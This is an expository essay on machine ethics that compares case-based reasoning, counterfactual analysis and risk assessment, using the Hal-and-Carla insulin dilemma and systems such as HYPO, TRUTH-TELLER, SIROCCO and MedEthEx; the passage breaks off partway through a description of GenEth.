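# Case-Based Reasoning, Counterfactual Analysis and Risk Assessment in Machine Moral Judgement

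## The three methods and the moral question put to them

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, try to build robots and software that take ethical considerations into account when they judge or act. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed the field in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* and found 48 such systems, most of which applied rules of conduct, added up benefits and harms, or combined the two.

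Lawyers, doctors and engineers have other ways of supporting a hard decision. They compare it with decided cases (case-based reasoning), ask what would have happened otherwise (counterfactual analysis), or estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is (probabilistic risk assessment). A smaller body of research applies these methods to moral questions. How much they can help a machine make moral judgements depends on what such a judgement requires and how much of that each method provides.

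### Three methods from law, medicine and engineering

Case-based reasoning means deciding a new case by finding similar decided cases and reusing or adapting their outcomes. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, break the process into steps: identify the problem, find a similar past case, use it to propose a solution, evaluate the proposal, and store what was learned for next time. Common-law courts use past decisions, called precedents, in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The court held the manufacturer liable although it had no contract with the drinker. A later court considering a different product must decide whether that ruling covers only drinks, anything people consume, or any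 article that can injure someone if its maker is careless.

If the facts match in all relevant respects, the court follows the precedent. If it finds a relevant difference, it can distinguish the precedent, that is, show that it does not govern the new case. Suppose a court has ordered someone to return trust property that a trustee wrongly gave away. A later court may let another recipient keep such a gift because she had already pledged it as security for a loan. Her reliance on the gift is a factor, a feature of the case that counts for or against a verdict. Case-based reasoning uses decided cases, a description of the new case and a standard of relevant similarity, and it produces a proposed verdict and the cases that support it.

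Counterfactual analysis asks what would have happened had something been different. The basic form of such a statement, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), is "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". A doctor whose patient took a drug and recovered may want to know whether the drug saved her. The doctor already knows both facts. What remains uncertain is the connection between them, and statisticians express that uncertainty as a probability. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, study the measure

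PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

Here X = 1 means that the patient took the drug, Y = 1 means that she recovered, and Y(0) is the outcome she would have had without the drug. PN, the probability of necessity, is the chance that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without treatment. Nobody can observe Y(0) for a patient who took the drug, so even a randomised trial generally gives only lower and upper bounds on PN.

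A numerical example from the same paper shows that a drug can be a bad choice for patients in general and still be the reason a particular patient recovered. Two groups of patients are equally large. In the first, 40% recover with the drug and 10% without it; in the second, 10% recover with it and 80% without. Across both groups the drug lowers the recovery rate from 45% to 25%, so a doctor who could not tell the groups apart should not prescribe it. If 100 patients from each group take the drug, 50 recover, 40 of them in the first group. At most about 10 of those 40 would have recovered anyway, so at least about 30 of the 50, or 60%, would not have recovered without the drug.

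Counterfactual analysis requires a record of what happened, an alternative to compare with it, and an account of how outcomes depend on actions, which is sometimes a set of equations called a structural causal model. The result is a statement, or a range of probabilities, about something that did not occur.

Probabilistic risk assessment lists what can go wrong and estimates how likely and how severe each outcome is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the procedure. Engineers first name the hazard, which for a reactor is damage to the fuel in its core. They then list events that could lead to it, such as a break in a cooling-water pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. An event tree traces what may follow, with a branch wherever a safety system works or fails, and a fault tree shows which combinations of broken parts would disable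 a system. Engineers multiply the frequency of the pipe break by the probability that a given chain of failures follows, which gives the frequency of that chain, and then add the frequencies of all the chains that end in the same outcome.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes three levels of assessment for nuclear plants. The first stops at core damage, the second continues to the release of radioactive material, and the third continues to injuries and contaminated land. Uncertainty grows with each level, since harm to the public depends on factors such as the wind. The result is a spectrum of outcomes, each with a range of possible frequencies. The agency warns that no single number can represent this spectrum, but many analysts reduce risk to one number by multiplying probability by severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's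 *Risk* (2007), that meaning of "risk" entered risk analysis with a 1975 reactor safety study. Similarly, multiplying the value of each possible outcome, good or bad, by its probability and adding the results gives the expected value of a choice.

### The Lost Insulin

Hal has diabetes and has run out of insulin after an accident that was not his fault. He may die if he doesn't get another dose soon. His neighbour Carla has insulin at home, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. Is he justified in taking it to save his life? Coleman discussed the dilemma in ethics, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon adapted it for machine ethics.

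*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) adds probabilities to the story. Hal's regular delivery is two hours away. He has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits, so he survives both with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes the insulin from Carla's house, she may not need it, or she may die without it. The stolen supply may also be too small to save him.

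| Hal's choice | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for both hours | Hal lives | 0.16 |
| Wait for both hours | Hal dies | 0.84 |
| Take the insulin now | Both live | 0.60 |
| Take the insulin now | Only Hal dies | 0.15 |
| Take the insulin now | Only Carla dies | 0.15 |
| Take the insulin now | Both die | 0.10 |

In this deliberately simple model, taking the insulin at once cuts Hal's chance of dying from 0.84 to 0.25 and raises Carla's from zero to 0.25. Hal cannot telephone Carla or call an ambulance, and the figures are assumptions made for the example. They give every method the same facts to work on.

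### What a verdict on Hal requires

Reaching a verdict on Hal involves several tasks. The first is to identify what matters: that a life is at stake, that the insulin belongs to Carla, that she may need it too, and perhaps that Hal lost his own supply through no fault of his own. The second is to predict outcomes, as in the table. If Carla later dies, a third is to trace responsibility for her death, since she might have died anyway. The last two are to weigh Hal's life against Carla's safety and property, and then to choose.

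Risk assessment is the method for predicting outcomes. It helps with weighing them only after someone has assigned each a value, and with choosing an action only after someone has adopted a rule, such as "take the action with the highest expected value".

Counterfactual analysis is mainly a method for tracing responsibility. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, explain why with the example of Juanita, a 55-year-old woman, and the cholesterol drug Lipitor. Judging whether she is likely to develop diabetes on the drug requires a forecast, and deciding whether she should take it requires two, one for each option. If she took the drug for three years and developed diabetes, the question would be whether the drug caused it. Dawid and Musio argue that only this last question calls for counterfactuals, and that its answers are partly arbitrary in a way that more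 information can reduce but generally not eliminate. The same question arose in court when more than three thousand women sued the drug's maker, Pfizer. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, and it found the individual claim unproven in both test cases.

Case-based reasoning covers more of the work of moral judgement, but less transparently. A decided case records which features a judge thought important and which of them prevailed, so a machine that reuses the case adopts what the judge noticed and how the judge weighed it, along with the verdict. The method helps little with prediction. Hal could not use a file of past thefts from neighbours to estimate how likely Carla is to die.

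Each method, then, depends on a moral input, a value judgement that the method cannot produce itself. In case-based reasoning the main one is relevance. Aamodt and Plaza mention a physician who is reminded of an earlier patient by symptoms rather than, say, hair colour. Medicine can test whether hair colour matters by checking whether patients recover, but no such test shows whether Hal's blamelessness should count in his favour, or how much. A counterfactual needs a point of comparison, and Carla's loss looks different when compared with a world in which Hal stayed at home than with one in which he took half of her supply.

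In risk assessment, the most obvious moral input is the measure of severity. For one calculation, Kolker and colleagues suppose that a death counts as −10 and two deaths as −20. Using these numbers commits the user to the view that Hal's life and Carla's are worth the same and that the badness of deaths adds up. Kolker and colleagues are wary of such scales. They note that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which few people would accept. Critics of official risk assessments have made a related complaint for decades, that hidden values in the analysis make people too ready to accept a risk.

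A method that needs moral inputs may still be useful. Two people who disagree about Hal can use the table to find out whether they differ over the danger to Carla or over the importance of her consent, and they would try to settle those disagreements in different ways.

### Advice, decision and moral agency

The machine's job determines when somebody has to supply the moral inputs. Some systems only advise. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, about 15% of papers concern systems that judge a situation and leave a human to act. The advice can range from a summary of the data to the action the system ranks best. An advisory system could give Hal the probabilities and let him decide how much Carla's consent matters. A household robot that decided alone whether to fetch the insulin could not leave that judgement to a person, so its designers would have to set the value, or a procedure for finding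 it, beforehand.

Some researchers conclude that machines should not act alone where people disagree about the right course. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that declining to act is also a moral choice, citing the debate over active and passive euthanasia. They add that a ban would forfeit benefits such as the reduction in road accidents that self-driving cars could bring. The objection is fair, but it leaves open who should decide which value a machine follows when people disagree.

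Producing sound verdicts also differs from being a moral agent. Himma's definition, which the survey quotes, says a moral agent can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in standard cases. Himma holds that this requires consciousness. Moor's often-cited scale has four levels. The lowest covers machines that merely affect people, such as a factory robot that replaces a worker. Next come machines with safety designed into them, such as autopilots, and then machines that reason explicitly with ethical knowledge. The highest level is for full ethical agents, which can also justify their judgements and so far include only humans. The three methods concern verdicts, and one can examine a verdict about Hal, and the reasons for it, without first deciding whether the machine that produced it has a mind.

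### Moral theories and how builders use them

Moral inputs often come from a moral theory, a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best total outcome. Deontologists judge acts by duties and prohibitions, such as a duty to help people in distress or a ban on theft. Virtue ethicists consider whether an act shows good character. The theories often agree. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man being harassed by teenagers. The utilitarian approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' amusement, the deontologist because she did her duty, and the virtue ethicist because she showed courage and benevolence.

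Where moral theories conflict, the choice between them is itself a moral input. Kolker and colleagues leave that choice to the stakeholders who must approve a system, meaning its owners, its regulators or the people it affects. Some philosophers, called particularists, doubt that any general theory fits every situation and treat moral rules as rough guides. Tolmeijer and colleagues count case-based methods among the closest a machine can come to applying that view.

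Builders can put ethics into a machine top-down, bottom-up or through a hybrid of the two. In a top-down system, they write in principles or other human knowledge from the start, and the machine applies them. This makes its behaviour predictable, but somebody has to translate general principles into terms precise enough for a computer, and some of their meaning can be lost. In a bottom-up system, the machine learns from examples that people have labelled, say as acceptable or unacceptable. It may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike its training examples. The survey associates case-based reasoning mostly with top-down design, despite its use of examples, since people normally choose the cases and describe their features in advance.

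Most of the systems in the survey were top-down, and a little under a quarter were hybrids. None relied on virtue ethics alone. Logical reasoning was the most common technique, and Tolmeijer and colleagues tentatively suggested that this was because programmed rules fit easily with deontology. Their survey predates the general use of language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and make decisions in words. These models learn mainly from examples, although developers also train some on written principles.

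More than half of the papers reported only an informal evaluation or none, and the field had no benchmarks and no consensus on what the correct output would be. Case-based and probabilistic reasoning were the least common techniques. Three systems relied on case-based reasoning alone, and one, a design for a home-care robot, relied on probabilistic reasoning alone. Counterfactual analysis did not have its own category.

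## Judging a new case by comparing it with old ones

Lawyers and moral theologians reasoned from cases for centuries before anyone programmed a computer to do so. To judge Hal by this method, a machine needs a decided case to compare with his. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a suitable one in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978). An unexpected blizzard catches a hiker in the mountains and threatens to kill him. He finds a locked cabin, breaks a window and shelters inside for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the hiker was plainly justified, even though the hiker infringes the owner's property rights and owes compensation. Suppose a machine has this case on file with the verdict "permitted", and someone asks it about Hal.

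### From a stored case to a verdict

The first step is to represent the cases, which means describing them in terms that a program can match. Someone might record the hiker's case as a threat to life, no safe alternative, no fault on the hiker's part, and the use of another person's property without consent. All of these entries fit Hal's case too. If the record listed "snow", "window" and "firewood" instead, the program would find nothing in common between the two cases.

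Next the program retrieves stored cases that resemble the new one. An early example is HYPO, which dealt with disputes over stolen trade secrets. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) calls it the first true case-based reasoning system in law. According to *HYPO'S Legacy* (Bench-Capon), it held 33 cases and described them with 13 dimensions, which are features that can favour one side to a greater or lesser degree. One dimension is how many times a company has disclosed its secret. More disclosures weaken the company's claim that someone stole it.

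HYPO ranked one precedent above another only if the first shared with the new case every dimension that the second did, and at least one more. In a dispute about the manufacture of blind rivets, one precedent shared three dimensions with the new case and another shared two. HYPO ranked neither above the other, because at least one of those two dimensions was not among the three.

HYPO compared the cases by setting out the arguments that lawyers might make. The plaintiff cites the closest precedent in its favour. The defendant distinguishes that precedent and cites counterexamples. The plaintiff then distinguishes the counterexamples, or finds a case that a plaintiff won despite the same weakness.

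Adapting a case means changing the old solution to fit the new facts. In the old case, the hiker owes the owner for the food and furniture. Similarly, the machine might permit Hal to take the insulin if he replaces it when his own delivery arrives, but this would protect Carla only if she could wait two hours. Finally, the machine stores the new verdict as a precedent that can guide later decisions, even if the verdict is mistaken.

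### Casuistry

This method's counterpart in ethics is casuistry, which resolves a moral problem by comparing it with cases whose verdict is clear. Catholic theologians, many of them Jesuits, developed it in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, partly to guide priests hearing confession. Blaise Pascal ridiculed these theologians in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57) for finding an excuse for almost anything, and "casuistry" came to mean dishonest argument.

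Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to revive the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked in the 1970s with an American commission on research with human subjects. They noticed that its members often agreed on whether a particular kind of experiment was acceptable, even when they disagreed about the principles behind that judgement.

On their account, a casuist begins with a paradigm, a case so clear that hardly anyone disputes the verdict, and with the maxim people usually cite to explain that verdict. The casuist then moves by small steps to cases with different circumstances, asking each time whether the maxim still applies and how confident one can be in the answer. Lending at interest is one of their main historical examples. The Church condemned it, taking the exploitation of a poor borrower as the paradigm. Casuists later considered merchants who gave up a chance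 of profit by lending, or who risked not being repaid, and concluded that some payment could be fair compensation.

A legal precedent binds later courts because a court set it, whereas a paradigm such as the cabin case guides judgement because people find the verdict obvious.

The medical ethicist Carson Strong turned casuistry into a five-step procedure. McLaren and Ashley (1995) took it as a guide for programming in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*. A person identifies the relevant principles and duties, lists the possible actions, and works out which factors can matter morally in cases of this type. For each action, the person then finds a paradigm case, real or invented, in which that action would be justified. Finally, the person decides which paradigm the actual case most resembles.

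The cabin case can serve as the paradigm for taking the insulin. The paradigm for leaving it might be a case in which a patient takes a neighbour's only dose and the neighbour is certain to die without it. Hal's case lies between the two, since Carla has a 0.25 chance of dying if he takes hers.

### Comparing two dilemmas: TRUTH-TELLER

TRUTH-TELLER, a program McLaren and Ashley built at the University of Pittsburgh, makes the kind of comparison that Strong's last step requires. It takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and explains how they are alike and different.

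The program cannot read a story, so each dilemma is entered as a network of labelled items. The network records who might tell the truth, who would hear it and who else it would affect. It also records how these people are related, what the truth-teller could do and the reasons for each action. A built-in hierarchy groups about 80 relationships under broader types such as "high trust" and "authority". Another groups reasons under fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Labels on each reason show how critical its consequences are, whether it is altruistic and whether an ethical principle supports it.

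In one case, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry, a children's baseball coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit. The program first aligns the two cases by pairing similar reasons. It pairs the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience with the opposing teams' claim to a game played by the rules, because both reasons fall under fairness. Nothing in Victor's case matches Terry's wish to set children an example of honesty, so the program marks it as a difference.

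TRUTH-TELLER then rates the strength of the reasons. Fairness counts for more in Victor's case because a client trusts a lawyer more than opposing teams trust a coach. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it rates higher on at least one other label, such as trust or altruism, and lower on none. The program then selects which similarities and differences to emphasise and turns the result into English.

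The text on Victor and Terry contains one argument that Victor has stronger grounds for telling the truth and another that Terry does. McLaren and Ashley also compared Victor's case with Josh's. A murderer asks Josh where his last surviving ex-wife lives. The program reported that these two dilemmas were difficult to compare, because a life depends on what Josh does.

Five ethicists graded the program's texts from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The first batch included two texts by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor, and the graders did not know which these were.

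| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by TRUTH-TELLER, on random pairs of cases | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by TRUTH-TELLER, comparing Victor with others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that this comparison is rough, since there were only two human texts and they dealt with different pairs of cases. Strong, whose procedure had helped motivate the work, was also one of the five graders.

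The graders' written criticisms are at least as informative as the scores. Several objected that the program never considered what would follow if the facts were different. One questioned whether "producing benefit" was a sensible link between wanting professional status and wanting money.

### Finding principles and precedents: SIROCCO

TRUTH-TELLER works only on a pair of cases that someone has already chosen. McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, searches for the cases itself. It covers engineering ethics, and its cases come from the opinions of a review board at the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American association with a written code of ethics.

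A code of this kind contains principles such as the duty to put public safety first. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to define these principles precisely enough for a program to deduce verdicts from them. The board's opinions offer a way round this problem because they connect principles to particular facts. An opinion might, for instance, connect the duty of safety to an engineer's silence about a structural defect. Over many opinions, these connections show what each principle covers. McLaren calls this an extensional definition, one that gives a term's meaning through its instances, as someone might explain "mammal" by pointing to dogs, whales and bats.

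A user describes the new case in a restricted language, largely as a sequence of events. Because two people may describe the same events differently, *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) presents a web tool meant to make the descriptions more consistent. It also tests how sensitive the first stage of retrieval, a rough selection of stored cases with similar events, is to small changes in wording. SIROCCO then checks how well the participants and the order of events correspond. From the best matches, it suggests the principles and earlier cases that the board had connected to the corresponding facts.

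McLaren tested the value of SIROCCO's recorded connections between principles and facts with an ablation experiment, which removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Without the connections, SIROCCO was worse at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new problem. The complete program also outperformed one that searched the full text of the opinions. McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, likewise found it more accurate than competing methods that lacked this information. The ablation is stronger evidence because it compares two versions of the same program, which isolates what the board's past use of its principles adds.

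SIROCCO does not judge whether an engineer acted wrongly. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that both of McLaren's programs avoid moral judgements, and that SIROCCO instead suggests information that can help a person decide. McLaren (2006) explains in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* that it would be hard for a program to make such judgements because moral theories conflict and all of them are difficult to program. The beliefs that people use in ethical decisions also vary widely, and many are inseparable from religion.

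Describing cases by hand takes a lot of work, and a recent successor, *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026), gives most of it to a language model. The system extracts nine kinds of item from an engineering ethics case, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints. Formal definitions limit what the model may list under each heading, and a person reviews the results. In a case about an engineer who used AI without being competent in it, the model listed 18 principles and 18 obligations, among other things. The system identified a conflict between delivering on time and validating the work, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

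In *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, Rauch and Weber (2027) tested the retrieval on 119 cases from the engineers' board. Their methods were 3 to 8 times as likely as random selection to find the precedents that the board had cited. They also did better than a search that compared sections of the opinions using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* reports a separate study in which people with engineering training found each of the system's five kinds of analysis helpful.

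Random selection is easy to beat, so the comparison with embeddings is better evidence of how well the method works. Matching the board's citations is a reasonable test for a research assistant, but a program could match every citation even if the board had decided its cases badly.

### When a precedent binds

A machine that decided cases itself would need a rule for when a precedent settles a new one. The philosopher John Horty developed such a rule from the legal systems that followed HYPO, and Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, restate it. Suppose that a precedent had a set of factors P in favour of the winning side and a set C against it. The new case has factors P′ and C′ on the same two sides. The precedent binds if

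P ⊆ P′ and C′ ⊆ C.

For a precedent to decide a new case, the new case must have every factor that favoured the winner and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*. If the winner's factors outweighed the opposing ones before, they must do so again when all of them are present and no opposing factor has been added. Horty calls this the result model because it relies only on the factors and the outcome.

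The table applies the rule to the cabin and to two versions of Hal's case. In the first version, Carla has enough insulin to spare some safely.

| Factor | Hiker | Hal, if Carla has plenty | Hal in the original story |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For permission:* life in danger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *For permission:* no safe alternative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *For permission:* not to blame for the emergency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
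| *Against:* enters and takes property without consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Against:* burns the owner's furniture | Yes | No | No |
| *Against:* endangers the owner's life | No | No | Yes |

If Carla has plenty of insulin, everything that favoured the hiker also favours Hal, and there is less against him. The cabin case is then a binding precedent, and Hal may take the insulin. In the original story, taking it endangers Carla's life. Nothing in the hiker's case corresponds to that, so a judge can distinguish the two cases and need not follow the precedent. Allowing Hal to take the insulin and forbidding it would both be consistent with the cabin case, so the judge has to find some other basis for choosing.

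Judges usually give reasons as well as verdicts, and Horty's reason model makes use of them. Let R be the part of P that the judge considered sufficient for the decision. The precedent now binds if

R ⊆ P′ and C′ ⊆ C.

R can be smaller than P, so a precedent may bind in more cases than it would in the result model. If Carla has plenty of insulin but Hal lost his own through carelessness, the cabin case does not bind in the result model, because the hiker was blameless and Hal is not. But if the judge excused the hiker because his life was in danger and he had no safe alternative, the cabin case binds in the reason model, because Hal meets both of those conditions.

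The reason model also limits how a judge may distinguish a precedent. The cabin decision ranks the judge's reason above all the factors against the hiker taken together. In the original story, a judge who forbade Hal to take the insulin merely because it belongs to Carla would reverse that ranking and make the case file inconsistent. To avoid this, the judge must include the danger to Carla in the stated reason.

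A factor is either present or absent, so this version of the rule treats a slight danger to Carla the same as a grave one. HYPO's dimensions distinguish degrees of danger. A judge who let Hal take the insulin when doing so gave Carla a 0.25 chance of dying would be committed to allowing it at 0.1, other things being equal, but not at 0.5. HYPO's designers also wanted to vary cases along a dimension to find where people's intuitions change, although Bench-Capon thinks the finished program used this idea less than one might have hoped.

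### The problem of relevant similarity

Horty's rule starts from a list of factors, each already sorted by the side it favours. Critics of casuistry doubt that anyone could draw up the list without relying on a principle. A person seems to need some general view about when people may take other people's property before they can say that danger to Carla matters and the colour of her front door does not. The judgement would then rest on that view, and the cases would only illustrate it.

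Legal history gives the critics some support. In one line of cases, courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car. Bench-Capon explains that all of them were dangerous but not visibly so. Comparing how the objects look or what people use them for would not reveal this. Rissland and colleagues point out that the doctrine of precedent requires courts to decide similar cases similarly but doesn't define similarity. Rissland (2006) calls similarity "a Cheshire-cat type of notion" because it depends on where one wants to get.

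Jonsen and Toulmin reply that people are often surer of a particular verdict than of any principle that might explain it, which was their experience with the research commission. On their view, people learn to recognise what matters in a case much as doctors learn to recognise an illness, and the maxims come later as summaries. Comparing cases can also reveal what matters. To test whether Hal's blamelessness counts, one can imagine a hiker who ignored a storm warning. If that hiker may also break into the cabin, permission does not depend on being blameless.

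This is a plausible account of how people learn what is relevant, but it helps a machine less. Somebody has to judge the careless hiker, so the machine still needs a moral verdict on another case as input. Somebody also has to think of varying the hiker's carelessness rather than his age.

Even the way a person records a factor can change the answer. In the example of careless Hal, the record left out "not to blame" but did not list "careless" as a factor against him, so the cabin case was binding in the reason model. If the record had listed "careless", Hal would have had an opposing factor that the hiker lacked, and the cabin case would not have been binding in either model.

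Some legal researchers responded to this criticism by adding values to the cases. Rissland and colleagues describe a model by Bench-Capon and Sartor in which precedents show which values take priority when two conflict, and a new case should be decided in the way that best fits those priorities. The cabin case would show that life comes before property, though it would not help to rank Hal's life against Carla's. The program GenEth also derives general principles from cases, using ones on which ethicists agree. Both approaches are partial concessions to the critics, since they treat decided cases as evidence for something more general.

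### Prejudiced and conflicting precedents

A case file can preserve the prejudices of the people who decided the cases. For example, a town's judges might have excused wealthy travellers for breaking into cabins in a storm but punished vagrants for the same thing. If the records list vagrancy as a factor against permission, Horty's rule requires the machine to condemn the next vagrant who breaks into a cabin in a storm.

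A casuist can answer that comparison also exposes prejudice, because a judge who treats the vagrant differently has to name a relevant difference. The formal rule partly supports this. If the records leave out social standing, the town's cases have the same factors but opposite outcomes, which is inconsistent under the rule. But if no wealthy traveller ever came before the court, its record of treating vagrants harshly would be perfectly consistent. In *Getting Down to Cases* (1991), a largely sympathetic essay on the revival of casuistry, the bioethicist John Arras worried more broadly that people who start from what their community already finds obvious may have too little distance from it to criticise it. Someone has to decide that the old verdicts were wrong, because a rule for following them cannot establish that.

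Precedents also conflict for ordinary reasons, such as two judges disagreeing. The standard form of Horty's rule assumes a consistent case file. Rotolo and colleagues drop that assumption in a system built on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Each stored case includes the chain of rules that led from its facts to its verdict. For a new case, the system finds the most similar stored cases, comparing both the facts and the obligations or permissions that follow from them. If the closest cases have the same outcome, the system adopts it. If their outcomes differ, it checks whether some cases have priority over others, and if that does not resolve the conflict, it leaves the new case undecided.

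Suppose the file contains both of Hal's paradigms and the system rates them equally close to his case. The verdict was permission in the cabin case and prohibition in the case of the patient who took a neighbour's only dose. In law, a supreme court's decision can take priority over an appeal court's, but ethics has no such hierarchy. Rotolo and colleagues mention that a system could rank cases by the importance of the values they promote. Someone would then have to say whether saving Hal or protecting Carla is more important, which is what the precedents were supposed to help decide.

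The measure of similarity also involves a moral judgement, because it counts the points on which two cases agree and so gives a match on trespass the same weight as a match on danger to life. HYPO avoided such counting, but it left some precedents unranked.

A tool for lawyers can reasonably leave a case undecided, because lawyers can look for further arguments. But if Hal had asked a household robot to fetch the insulin, an undecided robot would stay where it was, and Hal would face a 0.84 chance of dying while he waited for his delivery.

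## Deriving general rules from agreed cases

Few new cases match a precedent closely enough to be decided by it, but a general rule can cover more of them. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, spent more than a decade working on programs that derive such rules from cases on which ethicists agree.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen began with JEREMY, a program that applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism without using cases. It rated the pleasure or displeasure each person would feel on a scale from −2 to 2, multiplied each rating by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and added up the results. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they concluded that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, but noted that most ethicists reject it because it could permit killing one person to save five.

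The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross offered no guide except intuition for resolving conflicts between duties. The team hoped to fill this gap by deriving a rule from ethicists' verdicts on clear cases and then correcting it against further cases. John Rawls had described a similar process of moving between principles and particular judgements, now known as reflective equilibrium.

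### Duties as numbers

Their program MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The health worker has three duties: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy.

A person scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for seriously violating it to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands the situation and isn't being driven by outside pressure or by something like pain or irrational fear. Otherwise it scores +1.

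One patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Trying again to persuade him scores (+2, +2, −1), and accepting his refusal scores (−2, −2, +2). The ethicists judge that accepting is right. MedEthEx subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's, which gives (−4, −4, +3). The table lists the differences for all four training cases.

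| What the patient refuses, and why | Verdict | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic; religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Relief from some symptoms of a virus; untrue rumours about the drug | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life; false belief that the cancer has gone | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth; depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

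These are the positive examples. Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and produces four negative examples, which the rule must not cover.

Simply giving each duty a weight (*h* for harm, *g* for good and *a* for autonomy) would not work. The cancer patient's case requires 2*h* + 2*g* > 2*a*, so *h* + *g* must be greater than *a*. The religious patient's case requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*g*, so *h* + *g* must be less than 0.75*a*. No positive value of *a* satisfies both conditions.

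MedEthEx therefore uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. It found four clauses. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them satisfy any of these:

- autonomy ≥ 3
- harm ≥ −1, good ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
- harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
- good ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

The health worker should try again to change the patient's mind if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal.

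Suppose a new patient refuses the same antibiotic because of a false rumour. Accepting the refusal now scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2, and the other scores stay the same. Trying again minus accepting gives (+4, +4, −2), which satisfies the clause "harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2". Accepting minus trying again gives (−4, −4, +2), which satisfies no clause. Under the rule, the worker should therefore try again, so the one-point change in autonomy reverses the earlier verdict.

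The dilemma has 18 possible combinations of scores, from three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. Only four training cases were needed to produce a rule that covers them all. The combinations are less varied than they might seem, though, because nine involve a fully autonomous refusal, and the answer in all nine is to accept it. The rule also needs a person to judge whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, which may be the hardest judgement at the bedside, and to enter the result as a number.

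### Finding the duties as well as the rule

The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a general tool of the same name, which starts with no duties and builds up a list of them in a dialogue with an ethicist. One of the paper's examples is a car that can take control from its driver.

In the first case, the driver steers around an object into a clear lane. The ethicist names three relevant features (preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy) and judges that the car should not intervene. The differences are (0, 0, 2), and the reversed, negative case is (0, 0, −2). GenEth begins with a rule that covers both cases by setting a lower bound of −2 on every duty. It then raises the bounds until the rule no longer covers the negative case, which here only requires raising the bound on autonomy to −1.

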